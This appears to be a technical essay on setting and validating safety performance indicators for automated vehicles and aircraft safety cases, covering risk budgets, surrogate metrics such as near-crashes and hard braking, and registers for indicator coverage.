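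Thresholds for automated vehicles are usually based on how safely humans drive. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework requires the system to cause injuries less often than human drivers do, by some safety factor, at each of three levels of severity. In an example with simplified figures, a billion hours of manual driving produce 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, so the human rate for severe injury or worse is 150 per billion hours.

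The human death rate is hard to establish because it varies with the type of road. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*) notes that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. A baseline from the wrong roads could therefore cancel out a safety factor of five. The paper also cites a survey-based finding that the public might tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only a hundredfold improvement.

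Once they have a total, Werling and colleagues give each hazardous scenario a share. For short-lived events, they use the formula

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has happened. Engineers set the injury rate to the scenario's share of the budget and solve for the probability of wrong behaviour. The table works through one scenario, a pedestrian who steps into the vehicle's lane. Only the first row comes from Werling and colleagues.

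| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Severe injuries or deaths with human drivers | 150 per billion hours |
| Limit for the system, with a safety factor of 2 | 75 per billion hours |
| Share for this scenario, 10% | 7.5 per billion hours |
| Pedestrians who step into the lane | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Failures to brake that lead to a collision | 1 in 2 |
| Collisions that cause a severe injury or death | 1 in 5 |
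| Allowed failures to brake | 75 per million pedestrians |

At one pedestrian per 1,000 hours, a million encounters would take a billion hours of driving. An indicator for the whole system would be far too slow, so the engineers have to divide the allowance further. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a vehicle has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If the sensors fail independently, the vehicle can be expected to fail to brake in about 11 of every million encounters. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to give the same estimate.

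The sensors have some margin, since 75 failures per million are allowed and 11 are predicted. The vehicle fails to brake only if two sensors miss the same pedestrian, so if every sensor's miss rate doubles, failures to brake increase fourfold. They reach the allowed rate when each sensor misses about 2.6 times as many pedestrians as it did in testing. An operator could check this falsification level with a few thousand encounters instead of a million. But the level depends on the assumption that the sensors' misses are independent, which Werling and colleagues make in what they call a first analysis.

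The scenario rate needs an indicator as well. If pedestrians step into the lane twice as often as expected, the share of encounters that may end in failure falls by half. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) accounts for this by setting its thresholds from two figures, the minimum average time allowed between accidents of a given type and severity and the average time between encounters. For example, if a certain kind of impact may happen once in 10 million hours and the vehicle meets a pedestrian every 10 hours, it may hit one pedestrian in a million. On a motorway where it meets one every 1,000 hours, it may hit one in 10,000. A fleet that moves from motorways into towns could therefore exceed its accident limit even if its sensors work as well as before.

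### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai trace a budget from a top-level target to a count of failures in service. They call their numbers illustrative, but the numbers contain mistakes that would be easy to repeat in a real safety case.

Denney and Pai convert their target of one lateral overrun per million taxi operations into an indicator with three parts: a metric (the number of overruns), a threshold (one) and an exposure (a million operations). For a scenario that makes up 10% of traffic, such as taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, they reduce the exposure to 100,000 operations.

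If the target is one overrun per million operations and 10% of operations take place in the wet at dusk, a limit of one overrun per 100,000 of those operations uses the whole allowance and leaves none for the other 90% of traffic. To check an allocation, engineers can multiply each scenario's limit by its share of traffic and confirm that the results add up to no more than the target.

| Allocation | Limit in the wet at dusk | Contribution to overruns per million operations | Limit for all other traffic |
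|---|---|---|---|
| Denney and Pai's | 10 per million | 1.0 | 0 |
| Half the budget | 5 per million | 0.5 | 0.56 per million |
| The same limit everywhere | 1 per million | 0.1 | 1 per million |

Even a correct limit would take years to check. An airport with 200 taxi operations a day would have 20 in this scenario, so it would take almost 14 years to reach 100,000. A threshold of one event is also noisy, because an operator whose true risk exactly equals the target will still see two or more overruns in about 26% of such periods. Denney and Pai therefore also define indicators for the barriers, the protections that prevent an overrun.

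In Denney and Pai's example, the barrier is the backup for the position estimate. The figure of 99 in 100 used for it earlier was invented, and theirs is much lower. In 32 tests before release, the backup worked 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai represent these results with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the tests. Beta(24, 8) has a mean of 24/32, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of about 0.075.

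The paper bases the threshold on a range of success rates at least as good as the tests showed, from 0.825, which is one standard deviation above the mean, to 1. From this range, it concludes that at least 8 successes in 10 taxi operations, or at most 2 failures, would validate the barrier's performance.

Eight successes in ten is a rate of 0.80, which is below the paper's own bound of 0.825. More importantly, the threshold is stricter than the safety case's claim. A backup that works 75% of the time, as claimed, has about a 47% chance of failing more than twice in ten operations, so engineers who treated every violation as proof that the claim was false would reject a true claim almost half the time.

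A strict limit makes some sense for demonstrating good performance, which may be what "validate" means here, but it works poorly as an alarm. Lowering the limit to one failure, to respect the bound of 0.825, would cause more false alarms. A longer exposure helps much more, as the table shows for a backup that still works as claimed and for one that has deteriorated to 60%.

| Alarm if failures exceed | Alarm when the backup works 75% of the time | Alarm when it works 60% of the time |
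|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 operations | 76% | 95% |
| 2 in 10 operations | 47% | 83% |
| 32 in 100 operations | about 4% | 94% |

Engineers should choose the threshold and the exposure together, after deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate and the smallest deterioration they must detect.

**Updating the estimate.** The operator then lets the backup take over later than the safety case specified, and it fails four times in the next ten operations. Denney and Pai still count failures against the original requirement. This is the right choice, because some of those late takeovers would count as successes under the relaxed requirement, which would hide the effect of relaxing it.

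To update a beta distribution, we add the successes to its first parameter and the failures to its second. Six successes and four failures turn Beta(24, 8) into Beta(30, 12), so the mean, which is the estimated success rate, falls from 24/32 (75%) to 30/42 (71%).

That fall looks small because the 32 tests outweigh the ten operations. The calculation treats both as samples from the same barrier, but the tests were done on the original backup and the operations relied on the relaxed one. Ten operations are too few to establish a new rate, and an unchanged backup would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten operations. Even so, engineers who know that a protection has been changed should give the old tests less weight. UL 4600's provision on configurations guards against the same mistake.

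Denney and Pai then feed the new estimate into their model of how an overrun happens. The probability of an overrun in this scenario rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations. Dividing the new figure by the approved baseline gives a risk ratio of 1.49, which means an overrun is now about one and a half times as likely.

The risk ratio estimates how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai found that earlier work on dynamic safety cases lacked such an estimate. The ratio is also more sensitive than aviation's risk categories. In the example, the risk stays in the "low" category after the change, so an indicator based on categories would not show the change.

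However, most of the increase comes from the higher estimated probability that the runway markings are obscured. Denney and Pai infer that the markings must have been obscured at least four times, once for each failed takeover, and raise this probability from 0.05 to 0.067, or by a third. The backup's failure rate rises less, from 0.25 to 0.286, or by about 14%.

The two updates also count demands differently. The update for the backup assumes all ten operations needed it and that it worked in six. The update for the markings assumes only four operations needed them. Counting ten demands in both updates would give a risk ratio of roughly 2.1, and counting four in both would give roughly 1.7. Either ratio would violate a threshold of 1.5, but the published figures would not. Anyone who uses a risk ratio as an indicator needs a precise definition of what counts as a demand on each barrier.

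By Denney and Pai's own figures, the approved baseline does not meet the target, although they assume it does. The baseline of 1.6 overruns per 100,000 operations exceeds even the generous scenario limit of 1 per 100,000. Since the scenario makes up 10% of traffic, it alone would cause 1.6 overruns per million operations, while the target for all traffic is one per million.

A risk ratio of 1 therefore shows only that the system is no worse than when the authorities approved it. Denney and Pai use the baseline to define the ratio for the accident itself, but their more general definition uses an event's safety target. Against the target of 1 per 100,000, the ratio would have been 1.6 before the backup was relaxed and 2.4 afterwards. An operator should report the ratio to the baseline to detect drift, and the ratio to the target to detect a safety case that never met its target.

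In the example's second and final relaxation, the operator allows aircraft even further from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later and works about 96% of the time. The probability of an overrun rises to 24 per 100,000, a risk ratio of 15, and Denney and Pai conclude that the system now violates its target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Emergency braking still works more often than the backup, which works 71% of the time, but the safety case relied on the braking far more heavily. So thresholds for different barriers can't be compared without the model that connects them to the accident.

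### Time to respond

Engineers need time to notice a problem and fix it, so the warning has to come before the claim fails. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a straight line to successive risk ratios, whose slope shows how fast the risk is changing. They do not use the slope to set a threshold, but the calculation is short:

warning level = falsification level − slope × (time to notice + time to respond).

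Suppose the claim fails at a risk ratio of 2, and the ratio has risen by up to 0.1 a month in the past. The operator needs one month to collect enough data and three months to make a correction and get it approved. The warning level should be 1.6. If correction and approval took eight months, the warning level would be 1.1, so close to normal that random variation would constantly trigger warnings.

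A temporary restriction can solve this. Werling and colleagues write that BMW can deactivate its system on certain stretches of road if field monitoring shows a deviation. An airport could similarly stop autonomous taxiing in wet conditions at dusk. If imposing that restriction takes a day, the operator can keep the warning level close to 1.9 and make the permanent correction while the restriction is in force. The warning level therefore depends on how long it takes to make the system safe again, which may be much shorter than the time to repair it.

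The formula applies only to gradual change. A faulty software update can push a whole fleet past the falsification level overnight, and a newly published jailbreak can do the same to a language model. A warning level based on a trend doesn't help in these cases, so the operator has to rely on fast detection and a response prepared in advance.

### What a single risk figure hides

Both approaches can produce one number for the whole system, such as deaths per million miles. Koopman and Widen argue that such a net figure is necessary but not enough. Their objection is partly legal and ethical, because a technology can reduce total harm while increasing the harm to people who get no benefit from it. In their example, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus, and few people would call those vehicles acceptably safe.

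Their other paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, has a less extreme example, in which total deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double. The table adds numbers to this example.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated vehicles | Within a limit set at the human level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | No |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Total | 100 | 50 | Yes |

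*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that engineers treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together, rather than as a single quantity to optimise. These can include limits on net risk, individual risks and particular patterns of harm. In a safety case, each constraint becomes a claim with its own threshold, and a good result for one cannot offset a bad result for another. For example, a separate risk budget for pedestrians could be violated even while the indicator for total risk is satisfied with plenty of margin.

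Some of the budgets described above already do part of this. BMW's framework has separate limits for minor, severe and fatal injuries, which prevents a fall in minor injuries from hiding a rise in deaths. Those limits do not separate people inside the vehicle from people outside it. Limits by type of accident come closer to doing so, since hitting a pedestrian and hitting another car are different types.

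Separate budgets can also show which part of a system makes it safer. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to a car along with a computer driver. The braking prevents many crashes, the computer driver causes some, and the car is still safer than the average car on the road. It would meet a net target even though people would be safer driving the same car themselves. To detect this, the operator has to compare the same model with the computer driver on and off, in similar conditions.

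Dividing the budget makes each part slower to measure. Koopman and Widen give the US death rate as about one per 74 million miles. If a fifth of those who die are pedestrians, a fleet that matches human drivers would have one pedestrian death per 370 million miles, so a doubling of that rate would go unnoticed for a long time. An operator would have to count injuries or near misses to pedestrians instead, and then show that these predict deaths. More indicators also mean more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 64%, if the alarms are independent. These drawbacks don't justify going back to a single figure, but they are a reason to choose the groups carefully, starting with those who are most vulnerable or who bear risk without benefiting.

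Budgets by group still miss patterns unrelated to who gets hurt. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. The totals for pedestrians and for everyone else would both be within budget. Koopman and Widen want such negligent driving to be vanishingly rare whatever the totals are. That requires an indicator that counts the behaviour itself, with a threshold close to zero.

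## How do we know that a metric tracks its claim?

Even a well-derived threshold is useless if the metric does not cross it when the claim becomes false. The log must record events correctly, the events must represent the property in the claim, and a change in that property must show up in the metric early enough for somebody to act. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

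### When the log misses events

In an invented example, people reviewed every recording from testing and found that a vehicle missed 5 pedestrians per 1,000 miles. The engineers set the trigger 10% higher, at 5.5. Nobody can review every mile in service, so the operator counts misses with a reference sensor, which catches only 60% of them. A software update then raises the true rate to 8, but the operator counts only 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 misses per 1,000 miles, which is too low to set off the trigger.

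| | Testing | Service before the update | Service after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| True misses per 1,000 miles | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Share that the log records | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Reported misses per 1,000 miles | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Above the trigger of 5.5? | No | No | No |

The middle column shows that the reported rate fell by 40% on the day of release, although nobody had improved the vehicle. A team that compared the two figures would have had a reason to check the sensor, but an indicator with only an upper limit does not trigger an investigation when the rate falls.

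The engineers could divide the field count by 0.6, or measure the test rate with the same sensor, which would lower the trigger to 3.3. Either correction would have revealed the change. Without one, the true rate would have to exceed about 9.2 to set off the alarm.

Both corrections assume that the reference sensor keeps detecting 60% of misses. Fog can blind the vehicle's camera and the reference sensor at the same time. If fog reduced the share detected to 40%, a true rate of 8 would be measured as 3.2, just below the corrected trigger.

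The operator therefore has to keep measuring that share, which people could do by reviewing a random sample of recordings. At 8 misses per 1,000 miles, 5,000 miles of driving (200 hours of video at 25 mph) contain about 40 misses, enough to estimate the share to within about 15 percentage points. It would take less work to replay recordings with some pedestrian detections deleted and count how many of these artificial misses the reference sensor logs. This will probably overestimate the share, because the pedestrians a detector really misses tend to be hard for any sensor to see.

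When a metric counts reports that people write, it is uncertain even whether a higher count is better or worse. *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012), written for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, describes an industry analysis of over a million records. The analysis suggested that the best safety performers use their rate of near-miss reports as a leading indicator, treating it as a sign that staff report problems voluntarily. More reports may therefore mean that there is more danger or that staff are more honest. A limit on reported near misses would penalise sites where staff report honestly, while sites where staff are afraid to report, as they were at Texas City, would stay within it.

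### Near-crashes as a substitute for crashes

A metric can be logged perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Road safety researchers have studied this problem for decades because crashes on most roads are too rare for their counts to be useful. They use surrogates, which are more frequent events that they expect to rise and fall with crashes.

In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) tested near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes, using data from the 100-Car study, which filmed people driving in everyday traffic. A near-crash is an event in which somebody has to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. Guo and colleagues held that a good surrogate should have the same or similar causes as crashes, and that its frequency should be strongly associated with crash frequency in different settings.

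The data contained 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. For each additional near-crash a driver had, the expected number of crashes was 1.23 times as high. No contributing factor appeared only in crashes, which indirectly supports the idea that crashes and near-crashes have similar causes.

However, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic conditions, road alignment and surface condition. A fleet that moves to different roads could therefore have more crashes with the same number of near-crashes. Guo and colleagues also combined crashes and near-crashes to estimate how dangerous a risk factor was. The combined estimates were more precise than those from crashes alone, but always lower. This was acceptable for their purpose because a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is at least that dangerous. Underestimation is a bigger problem for an operator who wants to know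 how far risk has risen.

Drivers also reacted more often in near-crashes (95%) than in crashes (66%). In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires a last-second manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues were studying risk factors and do not count a driver's reaction as one, so they do not consider the difference an obstacle.

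A claim about an automated vehicle may rule out failures to react. An indicator that counts near-crashes can improve while such failures make the vehicle more dangerous. Suppose a vehicle gets into 100 conflicts, reacts in 95 and crashes in the other 5. Its detection then deteriorates, and it reacts in only 80 out of 100. If no other road user gets out of the way, near-crashes fall from 95 to 80 while crashes rise from 5 to 20.

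Other studies disagree about how well near-crashes represent crashes. Jonasson and Rootzén analysed the 100-Car data with extreme value statistics, a method for studying rare, severe events. They found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes in which the car struck the vehicle in front and near-crashes in which it almost did. By contrast, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a later study and concluded that they are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity. It leaves better surrogates for extreme crashes to future research, although operators most need surrogates for those crashes.

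### Hard braking and disengagements

Hard braking is easier to collect than near-crashes because nobody has to watch video. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. The braking data came from Google's Android Auto system, and most of the team works at Google. They found that 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had crashes.

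After adjustment for factors such as road type, ramps and lanes, road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California. But the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can be significant in a sample as large as California's, which had about 100,000 segments. An engineer who applied the Virginia figure in California would overestimate the effect about twelvefold.

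The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash data from roughly the ten years before, so the study identifies dangerous places but cannot show that a rise in braking precedes a rise in crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch in dates limits their finding to stable factors such as road layout. Their case study is a segment where two freeways merge within a short distance. It has over 70 times the average braking rate for Californian freeways and had more than 80 crashes in ten years. The layout can explain both figures, whereas an SPI has to detect that the same fleet has become worse on the same roads.

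Li and colleagues also found that segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes per mile than those with the lowest positive rate. Usually, these segments had no recorded hard braking because too few vehicles had driven there. A zero in the log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody was measuring, so an indicator should always be reported with its exposure.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes more generally that surrogates based on how close two vehicles come are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. This is a serious limitation for a threshold derived from a risk budget, which depends on absolute risk. One common surrogate is time to collision, the time left before two vehicles hit each other if neither changes course or speed. Many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers agree only that very low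 values signal danger. Correlations between surrogates and crashes also vary with context, threshold and study design.

Whether a metric is a good surrogate also depends on its purpose. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) notes that a good surrogate for the risk of distraction may differ from a good one for identifying high-risk drivers. Calling a metric "validated" therefore means little without naming the claim it was validated for.

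None of these studies tests disengagements, the occasions when an automated driving system gives up control or its safety driver takes over. Fewer disengagements do not necessarily mean a safer system. A company that tells its drivers to wait longer before they intervene will record fewer disengagements and run a greater risk. Once the safety driver leaves the vehicle, takeovers from the driver's seat drop to zero whether or not the system has improved.

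### Leading indicators at industrial sites

The Texas City refinery had a low injury rate and poor process safety, but one case cannot show whether the two usually go together. In *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested this at 1,086 US facilities that stored dangerous chemicals. They compared each facility's rate of occupational injury and illness with its record of major chemical accidents from 1996 to 2000.

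In the raw data, facilities that had an accident with a death, major damage, an evacuation or similar consequences had injury rates 24% lower than the others. This gap may reflect differences between industries. Poultry plants, for example, had many injuries but relatively small chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants had few injuries but large chemical hazards. Once Elliott and colleagues adjusted for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site, they found no statistically significant relation in either direction (p = 0.14 for accidents that injured someone and 0.091 for those with the other consequences).

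This null result is good evidence against relying on a low injury rate, but it does not rule out a modest link. Only 95 facilities had an accident of the first kind and 53 of the second, and there was weak evidence of more accidents at the sites with the very highest injury rates. The study also compared injuries and accidents from the same five years, so it did not test whether injury rates predict later accidents.

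Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, came closer to testing prediction. They surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer and compared the answers to 12 questions with incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. Sites where employees thought routine housekeeping was good had fewer environmental incidents the following year. The correlation was −0.42 for the most serious grade of incident that was common enough to analyse.

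Most of the other questions predicted little. For environmental incidents, 7 of the 96 correlations were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five. All seven were in the expected direction and four concerned housekeeping, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Employees' views on whether their site monitored its leading indicators adequately had almost no correlation with these incidents.

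Housekeeping also correlated with incidents in the year before the survey, at −0.28 for the same grade. Sites may differ in lasting ways that affect both their tidiness and their incidents. If so, the survey could help a company decide which site to inspect first, but a change in one site's score might not predict anything.

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) found a similar association with an event closer to a major accident. It surveyed 2,188 employees on 28 offshore installations, and installations with worse answers about safety tended to have more oil or gas leaks over the next 12 months. Leaks can start a major accident, but most do not, so the link between leaks and accidents still needs separate evidence.

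Bellamy and Sol concluded in 2012 that research had yet to find significant quantitative relationships between metrics and outcomes for major hazards. They also report a dispute over whether small incidents predict large ones. Supporters think small incidents reveal management weaknesses that also cause disasters. Critics reply that the causes may differ, and that attention to frequent events can distract a site from rarer, worse ones. In *Identifying safety indicators for safety performance measurement using system engineering approach*, Sultana, Andersen and Haugen accordingly want companies to establish how injury rates relate to accidents before using injury rates as an indicator of process safety.

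These studies justify using surrogates and leading indicators to decide where to investigate, but they do not provide a conversion factor that an engineer could copy into another system's safety case.

### Changes that show up too late

A metric can be accurate and relevant and still warn too late. Suppose the operator in the invented example fixes its reference sensor to record every miss, but reports the rate as a 12-month average. When the true rate jumps from 5 to 8, the average rises by only 0.25 a month and does not exceed 5.5 until the third month. A monthly figure would exceed 5.5 in the first month, but would cause more false alarms in a small fleet.

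Annual surveys are slower still. If a site's standards collapse a month after its survey, the collapse won't show up until the next survey eleven months later, even if survey scores correlate well with incidents. Engineers can check this link by recording when each step happens, from the event through upload and analysis to the decision, and comparing the total delay with the time available.

### Recalibration under UL 4600

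If the link is weak, UL 4600's remedy is to recalibrate the leading metrics against lagging results. For this to work, engineers have to write down in advance what the leading metrics predict, because otherwise they can explain almost any result afterwards. For example, they might predict from the current number of near-crashes that there will be two injury crashes in the next 10 million miles.

The comparison takes a long time when accidents are rare. To distinguish a correct prediction from one that is half the true rate, an operator has to drive far enough that the predicted number of accidents is about ten. The operator can then reject the prediction if 16 or more occur, which happens about 5% of the time if the prediction is right and about 84% of the time if the true rate is double. At a predicted rate of one accident per 100 million km, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that drives a total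 of 50 million km a year would need 20 years.

By then the vehicles will run different software, probably on different roads. Sultana and colleagues write that accident history is always out of date as a measure of present performance, because operations, training and technology change. Strictly, the operator should start a new count after every update that could change how near-crashes relate to crashes.

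Engineers can speed up the comparison by calibrating in steps, from near-crashes to minor collisions, from minor collisions to injuries, and from injuries to deaths. The first step may take only months, but the errors from each step multiply. If each of the three ratios is too low by a factor of 1.5, the predicted number of deaths is too low by a factor of about 3.4.

Successful intervention also distorts the comparison. If a rise in near-crashes leads the operator to withdraw a faulty update, the predicted crashes never happen. An engineer who sees only the totals may conclude that the indicator overestimates the risk and loosen its threshold. Calibration therefore requires records of every intervention.

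The standard's other remedy is to check the SPIs against data from other sources, which does not depend on accidents. In the invented example, these data could include passengers' complaints, insurance claims and reports from the public about vehicles that failed to slow down. Ten complaints in a month when the log shows no misses would be a reason to examine the reference sensor immediately. Ratiu and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee in advance that such data will improve the indicators enough, since there may be too much to analyse or the fleet's data may have gaps.

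### The argument to attach to each indicator

An engineer who adds an indicator to a safety case is also claiming that the indicator tracks its claim, and should support this with a short argument. The argument should explain why the metric would move if the claim became false, what could prevent the metric from moving, and which second measurement would reveal that. Explaining what could prevent the metric from moving matters most because a satisfied SPI never proves its claim. The table gives short versions of this argument for four indicators, with invented details.

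| Indicator | Why this metric? | What could keep it silent? | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles | The claim limits how often the vehicle misses people | The reference sensor misses the same people | Human review of randomly chosen recordings |
| Near-crashes per 1,000 miles | More conflicts should lead to more crashes | The vehicle stops reacting, so conflicts become crashes | A count of conflicts, including those without a reaction |
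| Late takeovers by the taxiing aircraft's backup | The claim limits late takeovers | The log starts only when the software notices a wrong position estimate | Comparison of the estimates with the airport's ground radar |
| Overfill alarms tested on schedule | Faults stay hidden in untested alarms | Staff sign off tests they did not do, or never check the float | Unannounced tests of some alarms with real liquid |

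The second measurement must not share the weakness of the first. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen would miss the same pedestrians. The second measurement can be slow and expensive because the operator needs it only for a sample of recordings, but that sample has to be random. If staff review only the recordings that the reference sensor flagged, they will not find the missed pedestrians in the recordings it failed to flag.

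Bellamy and Sol advise companies to look for new indicators, targets and tolerances when an indicator is always on target. A long quiet period is a good time to repeat the second measurement, since a safe system and a broken metric produce the same record. If the team cannot think of a second measurement, it should record this in the safety case as an accepted doubt and rely less on the indicator.

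## Does the set of indicators cover the argument?

A safety case can have well-chosen indicators for most of its claims and still fail because of a claim that nobody measures. A coverage gap is a claim, assumption or defeater that matters to the argument but has no indicator. Gaps are easy to overlook because dashboards show only what is measured. To find them, engineers need a record that links the indicators to the argument, and a way to judge whether the whole set is enough.

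### A register that works in both directions

The record can be a table, or register, with one row per indicator. Readers should be able to look up the claim for any indicator and all the indicators for any claim.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that suits a register. Automated trucks drive between logistics hubs, and their safety case excludes heavy snowfall. A truck that meets heavy snowfall must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. One claim is therefore that the truck correctly recognises snowfall, and the suggested indicator is the rate at which it fails to. The row below completes the example with invented details.

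| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Trucks recognise heavy snowfall in at least 98% of encounters |
| Defeater | Snow or dirt on the sensors makes trucks miss heavy snowfall |
| Metric | Share of the latest 500 encounters that trucks failed to recognise |
| Data source | Truck logs, compared with roadside weather stations |
| Threshold | 2%, or 10 missed encounters in 500 |
| Reason for the threshold | The risk budget allows one missed encounter per 10,000 hours, and trucks meet heavy snowfall once per 200 hours in winter |
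| Owner | The manufacturer's head of perception safety, with logs from the operator |
| System version | Perception software 4.2, sensor set B |
| Response | Cancel trips when the forecast includes heavy snowfall, and find the cause |

The threshold is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. If the operator opens a mountain route where trucks meet heavy snowfall once per 100 hours, the threshold has to fall to 1%. An engineer who saw only "2%" in the register would have no reason to change it.

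The owner may be more than one organisation. A matrix in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, makes the vehicle operator responsible for collecting indicator data, the manufacturer for calculating the indicators, and a regulator for developing the thresholds. Under UL 4600, developers choose their own thresholds.

The data source also needs care, because the people who choose the indicators often don't know what the vehicle can measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a German project with four prototype vehicles, where it was often unclear what information each group needed. In the paper's example, safety engineers want to monitor the probability that a vehicle misses a pedestrian at a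 crossing. The perception experts reply that this can't be measured directly while driving, and they offer substitutes such as the perception model's uncertainty estimates. The register should name both the quantity and its substitute so that later readers don't confuse them.

Some of these fields already exist in machine-readable records for AI agents. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives an example record for an agent that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The record lists detectors with thresholds (such as a confidence score below 0.8), logs the model version, and names a clinical board that reviews the results every 14 days. For a safety case, each detector would also need a claim and a reason for its threshold.

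A register with one row per indicator omits any claim that has no indicator. Engineers therefore also need a list of every claim and assumption in the argument, with any indicators for each. Software can help maintain this list. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes annotations on the nodes of an argument that let a tool list the assumptions being monitored, the claims that still need evidence from operation, and the nodes that a change affects.

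### Denney and Pai's consistency condition

Denney and Pai call the indicators, their metrics and their links to the safety case a "safety measurement basis". They want this basis to be consistent with the argument, which means that every indicator should have a reason in the argument and every quantifiable part of the argument should have an indicator.

They outline the condition with two mappings. F extracts the indicators from an argument, and G builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. Applying F and then G to an argument must give a skeleton that the original refines, so the original contains all the reasoning in the skeleton and possibly more. Applying G and then F to a set of indicators must return exactly that set.

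The skeleton starts from the accident and works back through its causes. Each step is a claim that an event is acceptably unlikely because the barriers against it work and its causes are no more frequent than assumed. The published fragment for the taxiing aircraft contains four events (a controller malfunction, unreadable markings, straying too far from the centreline, and the overrun) and five barriers, which makes at least nine quantities to monitor. Denney and Pai work out thresholds for two of them as illustrations, the overrun and the backup for the position estimate. An auditor of a real safety case would ask for thresholds for the other seven.

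The two equations alone would not reveal this gap. If F extracts only the indicators that engineers have already attached, an argument with no indicators satisfies both. F has to extract every quantity the argument depends on, whether or not anyone measures it, and engineers then have to compare those quantities with the ones the operator measures.

Even then, the condition covers only what the argument expresses as a quantity. The skeleton has no separate claim that the barriers fail independently, so a set of indicators could match it perfectly even if nobody checked whether a wet runway defeats two barriers at once.

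Denney and Pai have built a preliminary version of the measurement basis into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases. The software imports data in real time from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators over one or more missions, and links each indicator to events and barriers or to claims and assumptions. A table shows satisfied indicators in green and violated ones in red. A dashboard charts the metrics, ranks hazards by risk, and ranks barriers by how reliably they work.

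The listed functions do not include an automatic consistency check, so a table that is entirely green may still omit an important claim. The prototype's risk model also uses only average values, without their uncertainty, so a barrier that worked in 9 of 10 cases would have the same effect on the calculated risk as one that worked in 9,000 of 10,000.

### When is a set of indicators sufficient?

Ratiu and colleagues treat the sufficiency of the indicators as a claim that needs its own argument. That argument's top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: the set of indicators is sufficient, people collect and analyse violations properly, and they respond to them adequately.

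A sufficient set of indicators must meet three requirements. Lagging indicators must capture every violation of the claims about the whole vehicle, including each incident, loss and near miss. Leading indicators must predict losses early enough for the organisation to react. The set must also cover all the important aspects of the safety case. For these aspects, Ratiu and colleagues take six subclaims from clauses of UL 4600 and state that the list is incomplete. Engineers also have to update the indicators when the system, its environment or the safety case changes.

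Several of the challenge claims Ratiu and colleagues raise against their own argument concern coverage. The broadest is that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. Others are that the indicators attached to the claims may miss too many violations, that nobody can guarantee in advance how well leading indicators will predict, and that a large safety case will have branches without enough indicators. These objections are hard to dismiss, so a team can at most show that its indicators have been good enough so far and that it would notice if they no longer were.

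Ratiu and colleagues leave one claim unchallenged, that the mechanism for collecting violations is dependable, because they consider it less uncertain. That seems optimistic, since every later step in their argument depends on the violations it collects. In the earlier example, a reference sensor that logged only 60% of missed pedestrians hid a serious deterioration.

### Indicators for the indicators

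Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs, which monitor a set of indicators to detect when it is not working. One, described earlier, detects a backlog of unanalysed violations. The table summarises the other seven.

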